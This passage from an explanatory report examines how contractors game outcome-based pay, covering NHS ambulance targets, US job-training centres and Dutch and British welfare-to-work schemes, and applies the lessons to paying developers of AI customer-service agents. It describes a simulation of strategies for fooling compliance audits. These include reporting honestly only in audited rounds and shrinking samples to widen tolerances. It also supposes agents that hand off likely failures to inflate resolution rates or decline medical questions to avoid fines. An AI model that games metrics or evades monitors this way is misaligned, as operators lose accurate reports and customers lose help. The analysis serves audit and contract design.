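Suppose three agents resolve 50%, 60% and 70% of conversations, but a monitor scores them at 55%, 65% and 75%. Every score is too high, but the scores correlate perfectly with the true rates. If the developer of the worst agent learns to add 25 points, the scores become 80%, 65% and 75%, and the correlation falls from 1 to about −0.33. If all three developers add 10 points instead, the correlation stays at 1 and the test detects nothing. The test is therefore better at detecting uneven gaming than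 gaming that everyone does equally.

The correlation can also change for reasons unrelated to gaming, such as a recession. *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures* applies the test to a class of company measures that includes "economic value added". It uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among firms that adopt a measure with the change among firms that don't. This helps account for changes in the economy and for firms choosing their own measures.

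The bigger practical problem is that the test needs a separate measure of the true goal, which the payer usually lacks. An operator could get one by having people review a random sample of conversations before the monitor's verdicts affect payment, and another a few months after they start to. Because the reviewers and the monitor would judge the same conversations, the operator could also see whether the monitor had become too lenient with everyone.

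### Hospital and ambulance targets in England

In 2001 the government began to rate organisations in the English National Health Service (NHS), known as trusts, from zero to three stars each year. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) describes how a trust that failed its key targets could receive no stars and be publicly named as failing, and how its chief executive risked losing the job. Like the JTPA awards, these penalties depended on thresholds, but they mainly affected reputations and careers rather than fees.

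Reported performance improved. Ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of possibly life-threatening (Category A) calls within eight minutes. Some managed only 40% in 1999–2000. By the end of 2002–03, the first year in which the target counted towards their star ratings, even the worst reached nearly 70%. Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland adopted the same target, with different deadlines and no star ratings, and missed it by wide margins.

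*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) presents evidence that some of the English improvement was only on paper. A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Without such corrections, the number of responses falls fairly smoothly as times get longer, but some trusts' records had a spike at eight minutes and a gap just after it. An official study of hospital waiting lists found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Junior staff following incorrect procedures made some of the adjustments, while others appeared to be deliberate.

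Trusts also differed in how many emergency calls they put in Category A, from under 10% to over 50%, and the rules were unclear about when the clock started. One target required hospitals to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours, and some hospitals met it by moving trolleys into hallways and counting them as beds.

Some hospitals also delayed the start of the clock. Accident and emergency departments (A&E) had a target of dealing with patients within four hours, so these hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting it. This shortened the recorded time but kept those ambulances from answering other calls, so it did more harm than a false entry in a database would have.

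Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody had systematically audited the figures. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target. Officially, hospitals saw 96% of A&E patients within four hours in 2004/05, but only 77% of patients surveyed reported this. That was up from 69% in the survey two years earlier, so some of the improvement was probably real.

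Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about the four-hour target. Using data from all 155 hospital trusts in England, they found large improvements in waiting times between 2003 and 2006 and no evidence of the harmful side effects that others had predicted. Their coverage is far more complete than that of the scattered inquiries behind Bevan and Hood's paper. But they studied only one target, so their results don't bear on the altered ambulance times. Some hospital records could also have been inaccurate without causing side effects, since writing down a shorter wait need not harm any other part of a hospital's work.

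However, OHE, a health economics research organisation, summarises a study by its incoming director, Graham Cookson, which found that English waiting-time targets reduced waits at the expense of other measures of quality, such as readmissions. Bevan, one of the two researchers who gathered the evidence of gaming, nevertheless argued in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009) that targets had produced real improvements in care. Nuffield Trust's *Fact or Fiction?* attributes the improvements to central support and large increases in funding as well as targets.

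It seems most likely that services got faster and that some trusts also falsified or stretched their figures. Both can happen at once, as in the worked example where a higher fine leads the developer to spend more on both care and gaming. A later review changed how ambulance response times were defined. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, the new target was seven minutes, and the clock stopped when the right vehicle arrived.

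### A benchmark for audits

Regulators may soon face similar problems with AI companies that repeatedly report on their systems, as the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a simulation to test which kinds of misreporting each kind of audit misses.

A company reports a number between 0 and 1 in each of 12 rounds, such as the share of an agent's conversations that meet some standard. The true value changes a little at random from round to round. The company also chooses how many records to base the report on, up to 1,000. It follows one of five strategies:

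- Delay: report the true value from two rounds earlier.
- Drift: add 0.05 to the true value every time.
- Cherry-pick: produce five estimates, as if from five acceptable definitions, and report the highest.
- Attrition: when the true value falls below 0.40, base the report on 100 records instead of 1,000 and add 0.05.
- OffAuditDrift: report honestly in rounds that the auditor will check, and add 0.05 in the others.

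The auditor can choose from five policies. It can audit once, audit every third round, or audit four rounds drawn at random and announced in advance. Under the fourth policy, it audits every third round and also flags any report based on fewer than 500 records. Under the fifth, it starts with audits in two rounds and, if it finds a gap above 0.04, audits every round from then on.

In an audited round the auditor learns the true value, *m*, and compares it with the reported value, *r*. It can't treat every difference as misconduct, because a figure from a limited number of records will differ from the truth by chance. It therefore flags the report only if the gap is larger than a tolerance:

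|*r* − *m*| > *ε* + *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

Here *n* is the number of records and *ε* is any extra allowance the regulator grants, which is zero in the main tests. Burnat and Davidson set *z* to 1.96, so that chance alone would push an honest report past the tolerance about 5% of the time. For a reported value of 0.5, the tolerance works out as follows:

- with 1,000 records, 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.031
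- with 500 records, about 0.044
- with 100 records, 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 100) = 0.098

The auditor therefore catches a report that is 0.05 too high if the report is based on 1,000 records, but misses it if the report is based on 100. The company has lied by the same amount in both cases, but in the smaller sample the gap could be due to chance. By the same formula, the auditor needs at least 385 records to catch a gap of 0.05.

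The table shows the average round, over 30 runs, in which each policy first caught each strategy. Rounds are numbered 0 to 11, and a run without detection counts as 12.

| Strategy | One audit | Every third round | Four announced random rounds | Every third round, minimum of 500 records | More audits after a large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Drift | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
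| Cherry-pick | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Attrition | never | never | never | 2.0 | never |
| OffAuditDrift | never | never | never | never | never |

The Attrition row comes from runs in which the true value started at 0.30, low enough for the company to use the small sample in every round. Only the minimum sample caught it, at the first audit. The policy of adding audits after a large gap was triggered by the 0.05 difference and increased the number of audits to eight, but each audit applied the same wide tolerance and passed the report.

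Automated monitors make it easy to check every round, but Burnat and Davidson prove that even an auditor who does so will miss a bias of the right size if the company can choose a small enough sample. Requiring a minimum sample fixes that, but it also flags honest companies with few records. A developer whose agent handled only 300 conversations would fail the test however well the agent behaved.

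OffAuditDrift works only if the company knows which rounds the auditor will check. Burnat and Davidson therefore kept the random schedule secret and tried two replacement strategies. A company that added 0.05 in every round was caught in all 30 runs, in round 1.3 on average. A company that guessed the schedule and reported honestly in the guessed rounds was also caught every time, in round 2.1 on average. This is expected, because a guess of four rounds out of 12 has only a 1 in 495 chance of matching all four real audits.

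English hospitals show why the measurement schedule matters. Bevan and Hood cite British Medical Association surveys in which doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while A&E performance was being measured. The hospitals' figures may have been accurate for that period, but they were a poor guide to performance during the rest of the year.

Repeated checks also produce more false flags. When the simulated company reported honestly from a random sample, each audit wrongly flagged it about 5% of the time, but over four audits, 16.5% to 19.5% of honest companies were flagged at least once. A stricter threshold for flagging reduced that share to 6.5% or less. When audits took place every third round, it also delayed detection of Cherry-pick from round 2.7 to round 4.2. If each flag triggered a fine automatically, the threshold would determine how often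 honest developers were fined.

These results show what the audit rules can and can't detect, but not what companies will do. The data are synthetic, and Burnat and Davidson chose the sample sizes so that a 0.05 bias would fall between the two tolerances. Their simulated auditor learns the true value exactly, which a real one rarely could. The most important limitation for payment schemes is that the simulation has no payoffs. No developer earns more for a better report or is penalized for being flagged, so the simulation can't show which strategy a developer would prefer or how large a penalty would deter manipulation.

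### Choosing the most favourable definition

Cherry-pick is the least obvious case of metric manipulation, because a company can do it without reporting anything false. Suppose the shoe shop promises the developer a bonus for a "resolution rate" of at least 65% but the contract permits several ways to calculate it. In the month described earlier, the agent had 1,000 conversations: 400 verified resolutions, 200 contained, 300 escalated and 100 unassisted. The developer could report any of these:

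- verified ÷ all conversations = 40%
- verified ÷ all except unassisted = 44%
- (verified + contained) ÷ all conversations = 60%
- verified ÷ (verified + contained) = 67%

Only the last of the four earns the bonus. If the developer looks at all four and reports that one, this is metric manipulation, because it has raised the measured result without helping any shoppers. An auditor who recalculated the figure from the log would find it correct.

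The developer might object that the shop agreed to the contract. That is a good defence if the companies settled on the last formula before the month began. The shop could then set the target with that formula in mind, since 67% on it is the same performance as 40% on the first. A generous definition fixed in advance may be a bad deal for the shop, but the developer can't use it to make a bad month look good afterwards.

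A developer that chooses its definition after seeing the results can report the highest estimate, which tends to be too high even if every definition is fair on its own. In the simulation, each of the five estimates is right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The highest of five such estimates is on average about 1.16 standard deviations, or 0.047, above the truth, and the simulated reports under audits every third round were 0.045 too high on average. The expected excess would be about 0.023 with two permitted definitions and about 0.062 with ten. The shop could subtract the excess if it knew how many definitions the developer had tried and how much the estimates varied, but the developer has no reason to tell it.

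Zendesk's change to its automated resolution rate is harder to classify, because the company announced the more generous formula and did not change its billing. The new rate is a reasonable measure of how many conversations the agent handled without an employee, but a poor measure of how many shoppers got what they needed. If a bonus depended on the rate and the developer could change the formula during the contract, the same revision would be manipulation, even if the developer announced it.

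## Case selection, or favouring cases that score well

A developer can report every figure honestly and still raise its score by choosing which cases to take. This is called *case selection*, or cream-skimming. It differs from leaving failures out of the report because the developer never takes on the unpromising cases.

Turning cases away can be legitimate specialisation, as when an eye surgeon declines to operate on knees, and patients are better off for it. It becomes gaming when the contractor picks cases for their expected score rather than for the difference the service will make. Heckman and colleagues express that difference as *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, where *Y*₁ is a person's outcome with the service and *Y*₀ is their outcome without it. But outcome-based contracts often pay for *Y*₁ alone.

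Suppose a training centre has one free place, earns $1,000 if the trainee is in work three months later, and has two applicants.

| Applicant | Chance of work without training | Chance of work with training | Gain | Expected fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 85% | 90% | 5 points | $900 |
| Ben | 20% | 50% | 30 points | $500 |

The centre earns more by taking Ana, although the training would help Ben six times as much. But if Ana's chance without training were only 50%, she would gain 40 points and the centre would be right to choose her. Selecting people by score therefore reduces the total benefit only if those with good prospects gain less than others.

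Even if everyone gains the same amount, the payer can lose money. Suppose training adds 10 percentage points to anyone's chance of work, so a centre that trains 100 people produces about ten extra jobs. The centre will bill for about 90 jobs, or $90,000, if each trainee already had an 80% chance, but for only about 30 jobs, or $30,000, if each started at 20%.

### Stronger incentives and who got in

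The JTPA training centres had reason to prefer people like Ana because the centres' targets were based on trainees' employment and wages, not on how much the training raised either. The Act told the centres to serve people who could benefit from training and who needed it most, but those aren't always the same people.

It is hard to tell from enrolment figures whether centres did this. If trainees had better prospects than other eligible people, staff may have picked them for that reason, or people with better prospects may have been keener to apply. *The Impact of Performance Incentives on Providing Job Training to the Poor* (Cragg, 1993) tried to separate these explanations by comparing states. State governors decided how centres could win awards, so the incentive to select varied between states for reasons that presumably had little to do with who applied. The paper combined a 1986 survey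 of these rules with data on 3,252 young people who had been eligible for training under JTPA or its predecessor.

The federal government adjusted each centre's targets for many characteristics of its trainees, but not for ability or past work experience. Cragg (1995), in *Performance Incentives in Government Subcontracting*, points out that the survey of young people recorded both. A centre looking for easy successes would have favoured trainees with more ability or experience, since the formula didn't correct for either.

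Cragg estimated the odds of enrolment for young people who had worked 10% of the time since leaving school and for those who had worked 60%. In states with low unemployment and weak incentives, the less experienced person was 2.8 times as likely to enrol. Where incentives were stronger, the figure was 2.3, so centres seem to have shifted towards experienced applicants. But in states that let a centre that narrowly missed its targets appeal, citing unexpected difficulties such as an unusually hard group of clients, the ratio rose from 2.9 under weak incentives to 3.3 under stronger ones.

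These results don't firmly establish that money encourages selection or that a human appeal discourages it. The estimated effect of stronger incentives was far too imprecise to rule out chance (its t-statistic was 0.27, and researchers usually look for about 2). The effect of appeals was statistically clear, but the states that allowed them had shown a similar pattern under the previous programme, which had no performance pay. On average, selection on experience was no greater under JTPA than before it.

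Cragg also compared trainees' yearly earnings before and after training. They rose by about $2,100 more for less experienced people, which suggests that centres favouring experience chose people who gained less. Both groups gained more where incentives were stronger, although this difference wasn't statistically significant either. In Cragg's simulations, these larger gains outweighed the harm from selection. A rise in earnings is also an unreliable measure of what the training achieved, because people often enter training after their earnings have dropped, and some would have recovered without it.

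### Selection by staff and by applicants

In *Do the Determinants of Program Participation Data Provide Evidence of Cream Skimming?*, Heckman and Smith (2011) used data from four training centres and a national survey to study entry into JTPA in four stages: being eligible, hearing of the programme, applying and being accepted, and enrolling. Staff had no say over who was eligible and very little over who heard of the programme.

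Many people dropped out before staff could have rejected them. Only 35% of eligible adult men who weren't in the programme had heard of it under its local name, and 13% both knew of it and realised they were eligible. People with less than ten years of schooling were less likely to know of it than people who had finished high school. Anyone who only compared trainees with the eligible population would have blamed staff for the effect of this difference in awareness.

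An earlier study of Tennessee made that sort of comparison. According to Heckman and colleagues, it predicted that the share of trainees placed in jobs would have fallen from 70.7% to 61.6% if eligible people had taken part at random. Some of that nine-point gap was probably due to who knew about the programme and who wanted to join.

Staff had the most influence over enrolment, and the strongest reason to use that influence, because only enrolled people counted towards a centre's results. Centres sometimes helped people search for work but enrolled them only after they had found a job. A centre could in principle have helped ten people, enrolled the four who found work and reported that everyone it enrolled had found a job. This form of case selection is the least risky for the centre because it already knows the result when it chooses whom to enrol.

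Heckman and Smith consider the differences between centres their best evidence of selection. Enrolment is easier to delay for on-the-job training than for a class, and they argue that the centres offering more on-the-job training enrolled a smaller share of the people they had accepted. Their figures fit this argument poorly. Jersey City recommended classroom training more often than the other three centres did, but it enrolled fewer of its accepted adults than Corpus Christi, which recommended on-the-job training to about half. Heckman and Smith call the evidence suggestive and conclude that most differences between groups arose at stages that staff barely controlled.

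Some caseworkers also ignored the incentives. In Corpus Christi they tended to accept applicants with worse earnings prospects, apparently because they wanted to help the worst off. But in a model by Heckman and colleagues, even a centre that cares only about its trainees' earnings may take easy cases in a year when it has no bonus, so that it can win one and help more people the next year.

Barnow and Smith (2004) are harsher in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, concluding that performance systems induced cream-skimming and failed to increase the average benefit of the programmes. Jeffrey Smith co-wrote both pieces, so the two views may be closer than they sound, because staff did select but this explains only a small part of who ended up in training. The concern continued under JTPA's successor. Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that the need to hit targets might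 be the main factor in deciding who got services, as Heckman and colleagues note.

### Short-run scores and long-run benefit

Selection would have been useful if the people who scored well had also gained the most. Heckman and colleagues checked this with the experiment at 16 training centres, which had offered training to some applicants at random and refused it to the rest for 18 months.

1. They sorted people into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education and training centre.
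2. For each group, they estimated how much training raised earnings and employment over 18 and 30 months, by comparing people who were offered training with people who were refused.
3. They calculated how the group's trainees scored on measures like those JTPA used, such as the share in work on leaving.
4. They tested whether the groups with higher scores were also the groups with larger gains.

The relationship between the measures and earnings gains was close to zero overall and negative in many of the tests. In one test, the average hourly wage on leaving accounted for about 3% of the variation in earnings gains between groups. Some of this weakness is due to noise, because the gains of small groups are hard to estimate, so even an excellent measure would have predicted them imperfectly. But if the true relationship had been strong, noise alone would be unlikely to have produced so many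 negative results.

One explanation is that training can lead to further training. Someone who goes from a JTPA course to a community college may have no job on the day the centre checks, but much higher earnings five years later.

Scores taken three months after people left training were usually a worse guide to their gains than scores taken on the day they left. The Department of Labor's switch to three-month measures in 1990 may therefore not have made the scores a better measure of what training achieved.

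Heckman and colleagues found five other studies of the same question, with results ranging from mixed to strongly negative. The most favourable result came from a study of a programme that trained fairly similar people for a single occupation. That makes sense, because when clients start from similar positions, differences in their results are a better measure of the service.

### The cost of selection

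If scores barely predict benefit, choosing people by score is a bit like choosing them at random. It neither favours nor systematically excludes those who would gain most. Consistent with this, Heckman and colleagues found that selection made little difference to the total benefit of JTPA.

They ranked the women who were offered training by their earnings over 18 months, ranked the women who were refused in the same way, and compared the two lists. The bottom fifth of each list earned nothing, so training seems not to have raised their earnings in that period. The gain was roughly constant from there up to the 90th percentile, and larger at the very top. This method assumes that training doesn't change anyone's place in the ranking, which no one can verify. If the assumption holds, a centre's choice among women above the bottom fifth hardly mattered, but a centre that served only the bottom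 fifth would have achieved much less.

Comparisons by personal characteristics gave similar results. Women on welfare had poorer job prospects but seemed to gain more, so cream-skimming was slightly wasteful among women. Men who already had a job when they applied gained more in the first 18 months, so cream-skimming may have been slightly useful among men. Heckman and colleagues conclude that the case against cream-skimming has to rest on fairness.

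That conclusion is a little too strong. They acknowledge that the differences between groups of women could be large enough to matter and that their samples were too small to detect such differences. Overpayment is also a problem regardless of who gains most, because a centre with easy cases can win an award for results its trainees would mostly have achieved anyway.

### Adjusting targets for the mix of clients

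The usual remedy is to set a lower target for contractors with harder cases. Suppose 70% of trainees with a high-school diploma normally find work, and 50% of those without one. A centre's target could then be

70% × (share with a diploma) + 50% × (share without)

A centre with equal numbers of each has a target of 60%. If it admits only high-school graduates, its expected result rises to 70%, but so does its target, so it gains nothing. The federal government's version used a regression, a statistical formula that estimated from earlier years' records how each of several characteristics affected results.

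The federal formula may explain why selection at the four centres was modest. Heckman and Smith note that all the states involved used the formula, and that it included many of the characteristics they examined. Centres may have been quite willing to select but had little to gain from it. A contract that pays a flat price for every success might therefore lead to more selection than JTPA did.

Centres still have an incentive to select people on any characteristic the formula leaves out. Suppose half of the people without a diploma have worked recently, and 65% of these recent workers normally find jobs, compared with 35% of the others. A centre that takes only recent workers from this group will beat its 50% target by 15 points even if its training has no effect.

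In *Curbing Cream-Skimming*, Courty, Kim and Marschke (2009) tested how staff respond to changes in a group's "shadow price", which is how much a centre's rewards implicitly favour enrolling someone from that group. When a group's shadow price rose, caseworkers enrolled more people from it. The additional people did less well than others from the same group, as one would expect if caseworkers had already taken the strongest candidates. Courty and colleagues conclude that such incentives reduce selection between groups but leave room for it within them.

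Cragg preferred to pay centres for the rise in each person's earnings from before training to after it. Centres would then no longer be paid for choosing people with good prospects, but they would have a reason to choose people whose earnings were temporarily low. JTPA judged eligibility on family income over six months, so, as Heckman and Smith point out, skilled and normally well-paid workers could qualify after a few months without a job. Many of them would have shown a large rise just by returning to their usual pay.

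### Cases an AI developer might avoid

AI contracts create similar incentives, but the examples below are predictions, not reports of what any developer has done.

A developer can select cases at several points. It can sell to shops whose customers ask where their parcel is, and avoid insurers whose customers dispute claims. It can offer its agent only for certain tasks, or only in the languages where the monitor passes most conversations. If it faces penalties, it can stay out of jurisdictions with strict consumer law. Once the agent is running, it can refuse a request or hand it to a human.

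The strength of the incentive depends on how the developer is paid. If an attempt costs the developer 50 cents and a resolution earns it $2, it makes money on any request with more than a 25% chance of success, so it has reason to attempt fairly difficult ones. If the shoe shop pays a bonus for resolving 70% of the conversations that the agent keeps, the developer does better by getting rid of any request with less than a 70% chance of success.

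In the month described earlier, the agent resolved 400 of the 600 conversations it kept, or 67%. If it learned to recognise half of the failures in advance and hand those conversations to an employee, its rate would rise to 400 out of 500, or 80%, and the developer would earn the bonus without the agent resolving any more conversations than before. The 100 shoppers might well be happier with a person, but the shop would have to pay for that person's time. Counting handovers in the denominator, as Zendesk's automated resolution rate does, removes this incentive.

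Some of the best-scoring conversations may also be worth little to the operator. A shopper who asks for the link to the returns page will probably be satisfied, but might have found it in ten seconds without help. This shopper is like Ana, and the shop pays the same $2 for this conversation as for one that sorts out a lost refund.

Operators could pay more for harder cases, perhaps $2 for a conversation in English and $3 for one in Polish if the agent usually does worse in Polish. The JTPA evidence suggests that the developer would then take on more Polish conversations and start with the easiest ones. Operators have an advantage over the Department of Labor because a log records much more about each case than a training centre's files did. But the developer sees the same log and also knows from its own tests where the agent tends to fail.

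### An agent that escalates medical questions

Case selection can be hard to tell from good judgement. Suppose a pharmacy's website has an agent that answers questions about orders but passes every medical question to a pharmacist. The developer earns $2 per resolution and pays $50 whenever the monitor flags a medical answer as unsafe. If the monitor flags 5% of the agent's medical answers, the expected penalty is $2.50 per answer, so the developer loses money on average by letting the agent answer medical questions.

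If the flags are accurate, whether this is case selection depends on the pharmacist. If only 1% of the pharmacist's answers are unsafe, every 100 handovers prevent about four unsafe answers, which is sensible specialisation even if the developer did it for the money. If 5% of the pharmacist's answers are also unsafe, customers wait longer and are no safer. If no pharmacist is on duty at night, a handover is a refusal, which could be worse for the customer than an answer that is safe 95% of the time.

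The developer has the same incentive in all of these situations, because it weighs the fee against the fine, whether or not the agent would answer better than the pharmacist. The logs would also look the same. To find out which situation it is in, the pharmacy could have the agent draft answers to a random sample of medical questions without sending them. A second pharmacist could then grade the drafts alongside the first pharmacist's replies, without knowing which are which.

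A sudden change in handovers would be a weaker clue. At a fine of $30, the expected penalty is $1.50, so the developer would let the agent answer. If the pharmacy raised the fine to $50 and handovers jumped the same week, the fine would almost certainly be the cause. But the fine is meant to make the developer hand over questions its agent answers badly, so the pharmacy would still need the comparison with the pharmacist.

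The pharmacy could also forbid handovers. The agent might then accept every medical question and reply only that the customer should see a doctor.

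## Parking, or neglecting cases unlikely to pay

A contractor that can't turn anyone away can still park the people who are unlikely to earn it a payment, by doing little for them. Parking can replace case selection because the contractor can still work out who is likely to succeed and divide its staff's time accordingly.

Having to accept everyone changes what the contractor gains from helping each person. In the earlier example, a centre that could admit only one applicant preferred Ana, whose chance of work would rise from 85% to 90% with training, to Ben, whose chance would rise from 20% to 50%. Now suppose the centre must accept both but has only one training place. It will probably collect the $1,000 fee for Ana even if it does nothing, so training Ana adds only $50 to its expected income, while training Ben adds $300. The centre trains Ben, as the payer would want. In general, a contractor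 that has already accepted a case gains from helping if

payment × increase in the chance of payment > cost of the help

If training costs $400, the centre trains neither of them, and Ben is parked. The same happens to people the contractor could help a lot without getting them to the paid result. Someone who has been out of work for 15 years might need a year of treatment and voluntary work before applying for jobs. If that year raises their chance of a job within the contract period from 1% to 4%, the improvement is worth $30 to the centre.

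### Results-based pay in the Netherlands

Parking is hard to observe because outsiders can rarely see how much contractors spend on each client. Koning and Heinrich (2013), in *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects*, looked for indirect signs of it in the Netherlands. They studied about 244,000 unemployed and disabled people whom the Dutch benefit administration assigned to private job-placement companies from 2002 to 2005. The administration sorted people into 18 broad types, such as "unemployed, good job prospects", and assigned them in groups averaging 29 clients. Companies bid for a type of client without knowing which individuals they would get.

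At first, a company typically received about half its money as a fixed amount and the rest when a client found a job. The government then moved towards paying only for placements. Such contracts were almost unknown in 2002 but covered more than half of new clients in 2005. The administration set the terms before companies bid, so companies couldn't negotiate them.

Koning and Heinrich used a difference-in-differences design, with the client types that stayed on partly fixed pay as the comparison group. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. When they allowed the trends to differ, the estimated effect on job placements hardly changed.

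The table shows the estimated effects of full results-based pay, in percentage points. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Clients | Company sent them back | Didn't start for other reasons | Found a job | Found a job with a contract over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.6 | +2.3 | +2.1* | −0.6 |
| Unemployed | −0.1 | −0.1 | +2.8* | +0.5 |
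| Disabled | +1.4* | +5.5* | +1.2 | −2.1 |
| Groups under 50 | +1.2* | +5.1* | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| Groups of 50 or more | +0.4 | +1.6 | +2.7* | −0.4 |

More unemployed people found jobs, but most of the extra jobs had contracts of six to twelve months. Disabled people as a whole didn't clearly gain. They found more short-term jobs and, less certainly, fewer long-term ones.

The first two columns concern selection. Companies could send unsuitable clients back, but returning many would hurt their chances of future contracts, and they returned only about 2%. About 14% never started for other reasons, such as having already found a job or not having a plan approved by the administration. These cases didn't count against the company, so discouraging clients from starting would have been a safer way to select than sending them back. Both kinds of loss rose under full results-based pay in small groups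 and among disabled people.

One likely reason is risk. If each client has a 20% chance of finding a job, a company with ten clients has an 11% chance of earning nothing. With 50 clients, that chance is about 1 in 70,000.

To detect parking, Koning and Heinrich used the time that successful clients took to find work. Suppose two companies each place 40 of their 100 clients:

- The first helps everyone. It places 30 easier clients after an average of 10 months and 10 harder ones after 18 months, so the overall average is 12 months.
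- The second parks the harder clients. It places 38 easier ones after 8 months and two harder ones after 18, so the average is 8.5 months.

The second company looks faster because its average includes hardly any difficult cases. But a company that got better at helping everyone would also have shorter searches, and it would place more people. Koning and Heinrich therefore calculated how much shorter searches should be given the change in placements, and checked whether they had shortened by more than that.

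Disabled clients who found work did so in about 17% less time under full results-based pay. The change in placements would explain only about 3%, which suggests parking. There was no sign of parking among unemployed people. Searches in small groups were also shorter than expected, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance, so the evidence for selection in small groups is stronger than the evidence for parking.

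Even the result for disabled people has other possible explanations. A company could speed up the easier placements without doing less for the rest. And if many of the extra people who never started would have been slow to find work, the average would fall without any parking. The study also provides little evidence about the hardest cases, because nearly all the clients in the specifically disabled categories who moved to full results-based pay were people whom caseworkers had rated as having good job prospects.

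Koning and Heinrich conclude that gaming had little effect on the programme's overall outcomes. Their estimate of the rise in placements stayed the same when they stopped adjusting for selection, which suggests that companies didn't raise placements by getting rid of difficult clients. But this result is an average, and they think parking could well have made services for disabled people both less effective and less fair. They add that parking could be efficient if the people parked would have gained least from help.

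The government later took clients with good prospects back in-house and left those with poor prospects to private companies. Koning and Heinrich note that their findings support nearly the opposite policy, since results-based pay had worked best for the clients the government took back.

### The Work Programme's payment bands

Britain tried to prevent parking by paying more for harder cases. Its Work Programme took on almost two million people, mostly long-term unemployed, between 2011 and 2017. The government assigned them at random to one of two or three main contractors in each area. A contractor had to accept everyone it was sent, had two years to help each person, and could largely choose how. The government paid the contractor once a person had worked for a total of three or six months, and again for every four weeks of work after that. Until 2014, it also paid a small fee for each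 new participant.

The National Audit Office's *The Work Programme* (2014) lists nine payment bands, based mainly on the benefit a person was claiming. Excluding the starting fee, a contractor could earn up to £3,410 per person for jobseekers aged 18 to 24, £3,995 for older jobseekers and £5,110 for people leaving prison. The maximum was £5,900 for most new claimants of Employment and Support Allowance (ESA), a benefit for people whose health limits their ability to work. The highest band, £13,120, was for ESA claimants who had previously received Incapacity Benefit, an older sickness benefit.

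In early results, 11% of new ESA claimants who had completed the programme had found lasting work. The government had expected 22%, and the figure under an earlier scheme was about 12%. In 20 contracts that the National Audit Office reviewed, contractors had cut their planned spending on each new ESA claimant from £1,360 to £630.

The payments help explain why. The table shows the maximum payment multiplied by the share of people who found lasting work, which is the most a contractor could expect to earn from an average participant. Actual income would have been lower, since many people didn't keep their jobs long enough for the contractor to collect every later payment.

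| | Jobseekers aged 25 and over | New ESA claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum payment | £3,995 | £5,900 |
| Income per person at the expected success rate | £1,558 (39%) | £1,298 (22%) |
| Income per person at the early success rate | £1,079 (27%) | £649 (11%) |
| Revised spending plan per person | £870 | £630 |

The higher payment for ESA claimants didn't make up for their lower chance of success. At the early success rates, it would have had to be about £9,800 for the two groups to be worth the same. Contractors made much the same argument to the National Audit Office. The return on extra help was probably even worse. At a payment of £5,900, spending £1,360 on someone pays for itself only if it raises their chance of lasting work by at least 23 percentage points, and only 11% were finding such work.

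Lower spending doesn't prove that contractors parked people. They also told the National Audit Office that they had switched to group sessions and less frequent contact, which could suit people who were less ready for work.

The bands were also too broad. Carter and Whitworth (2015), in *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes*, used a national household survey to find 528 people who resembled participants in four of the main bands, and followed them for about a year. A person's band was almost no help in predicting whether they would find lasting work, because nearly all the variation was between people in the same band. A statistical model using personal characteristics did better. Of the tenth of people it rated most likely to find lasting work, about 37% did, compared with less than 2% of the tenth it rated least likely. The sample was small, but the results suggest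 that a contractor could have been paid the same for people with very different prospects. As with the adjusted targets for US training centres, higher payments for a group leave contractors free to favour the people in it who are easiest to help.

Carter and Whitworth proposed basing a few new bands on people's predicted chances of finding work, as Australia did. They also quote a subcontractor who said some contractors colour-coded their clients. "Green" clients came in once or twice a week, "amber" clients came in about once a fortnight, and "red" clients might get one phone call a month. The subcontractor said parking was happening, although nobody used the word.

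Interviews and surveys for the Department for Work and Pensions' *Work Programme evaluation* (2014) found that the advisers who decided what help to offer didn't always know a person's band or what a success would pay. This made it harder for them to discriminate by band, but it also meant that a higher price gave them no reason to do more. In a summary of that research, Foster, Metcalf and colleagues report that the bands had little effect on whom contractors prioritised. Contractors said that people's needs varied too much within each band, that the payment system was too complex to use in managing services, and that supporting the hardest cases sometimes cost more than it could earn them.

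The government had a second safeguard, minimum standards of service, but let contractors write their own. The 18 contractors produced 212 standards, which officials couldn't monitor effectively. Officials also checked 1,000 random case files a month, and one analysis found that 46% of participants had had no contact with their contractor in the previous two months. This is limited evidence of parking because, as the National Audit Office explains, the sample included people who had already left the programme, and because officials hadn't separated the results by payment band.

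The final figures were better than the early ones. *Work Programme statistical summary* (Mackenzie and Kerr, 2020) reports that 32% of all participants found lasting work. Four of the five broad groups did better than expected, perhaps partly because the government had since lowered its expectations for ESA claimants. In the fifth, a mixed group of ESA and Incapacity Benefit claimants, 12% found lasting work against an expected 18%. This group included the £13,120 band, so even the highest price didn't ensure good results, though the group also included people in some of the cheapest bands.

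Kay and Marlow (2020), in *The Work Programme*, compared jobseekers aged 25 and over who became eligible just before the programme closed with similar people who would have become eligible just after. They estimate that taking part added about 46 days of work over two years. They didn't measure the effect on disabled claimants, but mention earlier research suggesting the programme worked less well for older people and those with health problems.

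Public Finance's *PAC highlights Work Programme flaws* reported that Margaret Hodge, who chaired Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, said the higher payments had not stopped contractors from parking people. That seems right, but parking might have been worse without the bands. No similar group of contractors received a flat price, so there is nothing to compare against. The Committee's *Work programme* recommended using control groups in future so that the government could measure what its schemes added.

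### Pupils near the pass mark

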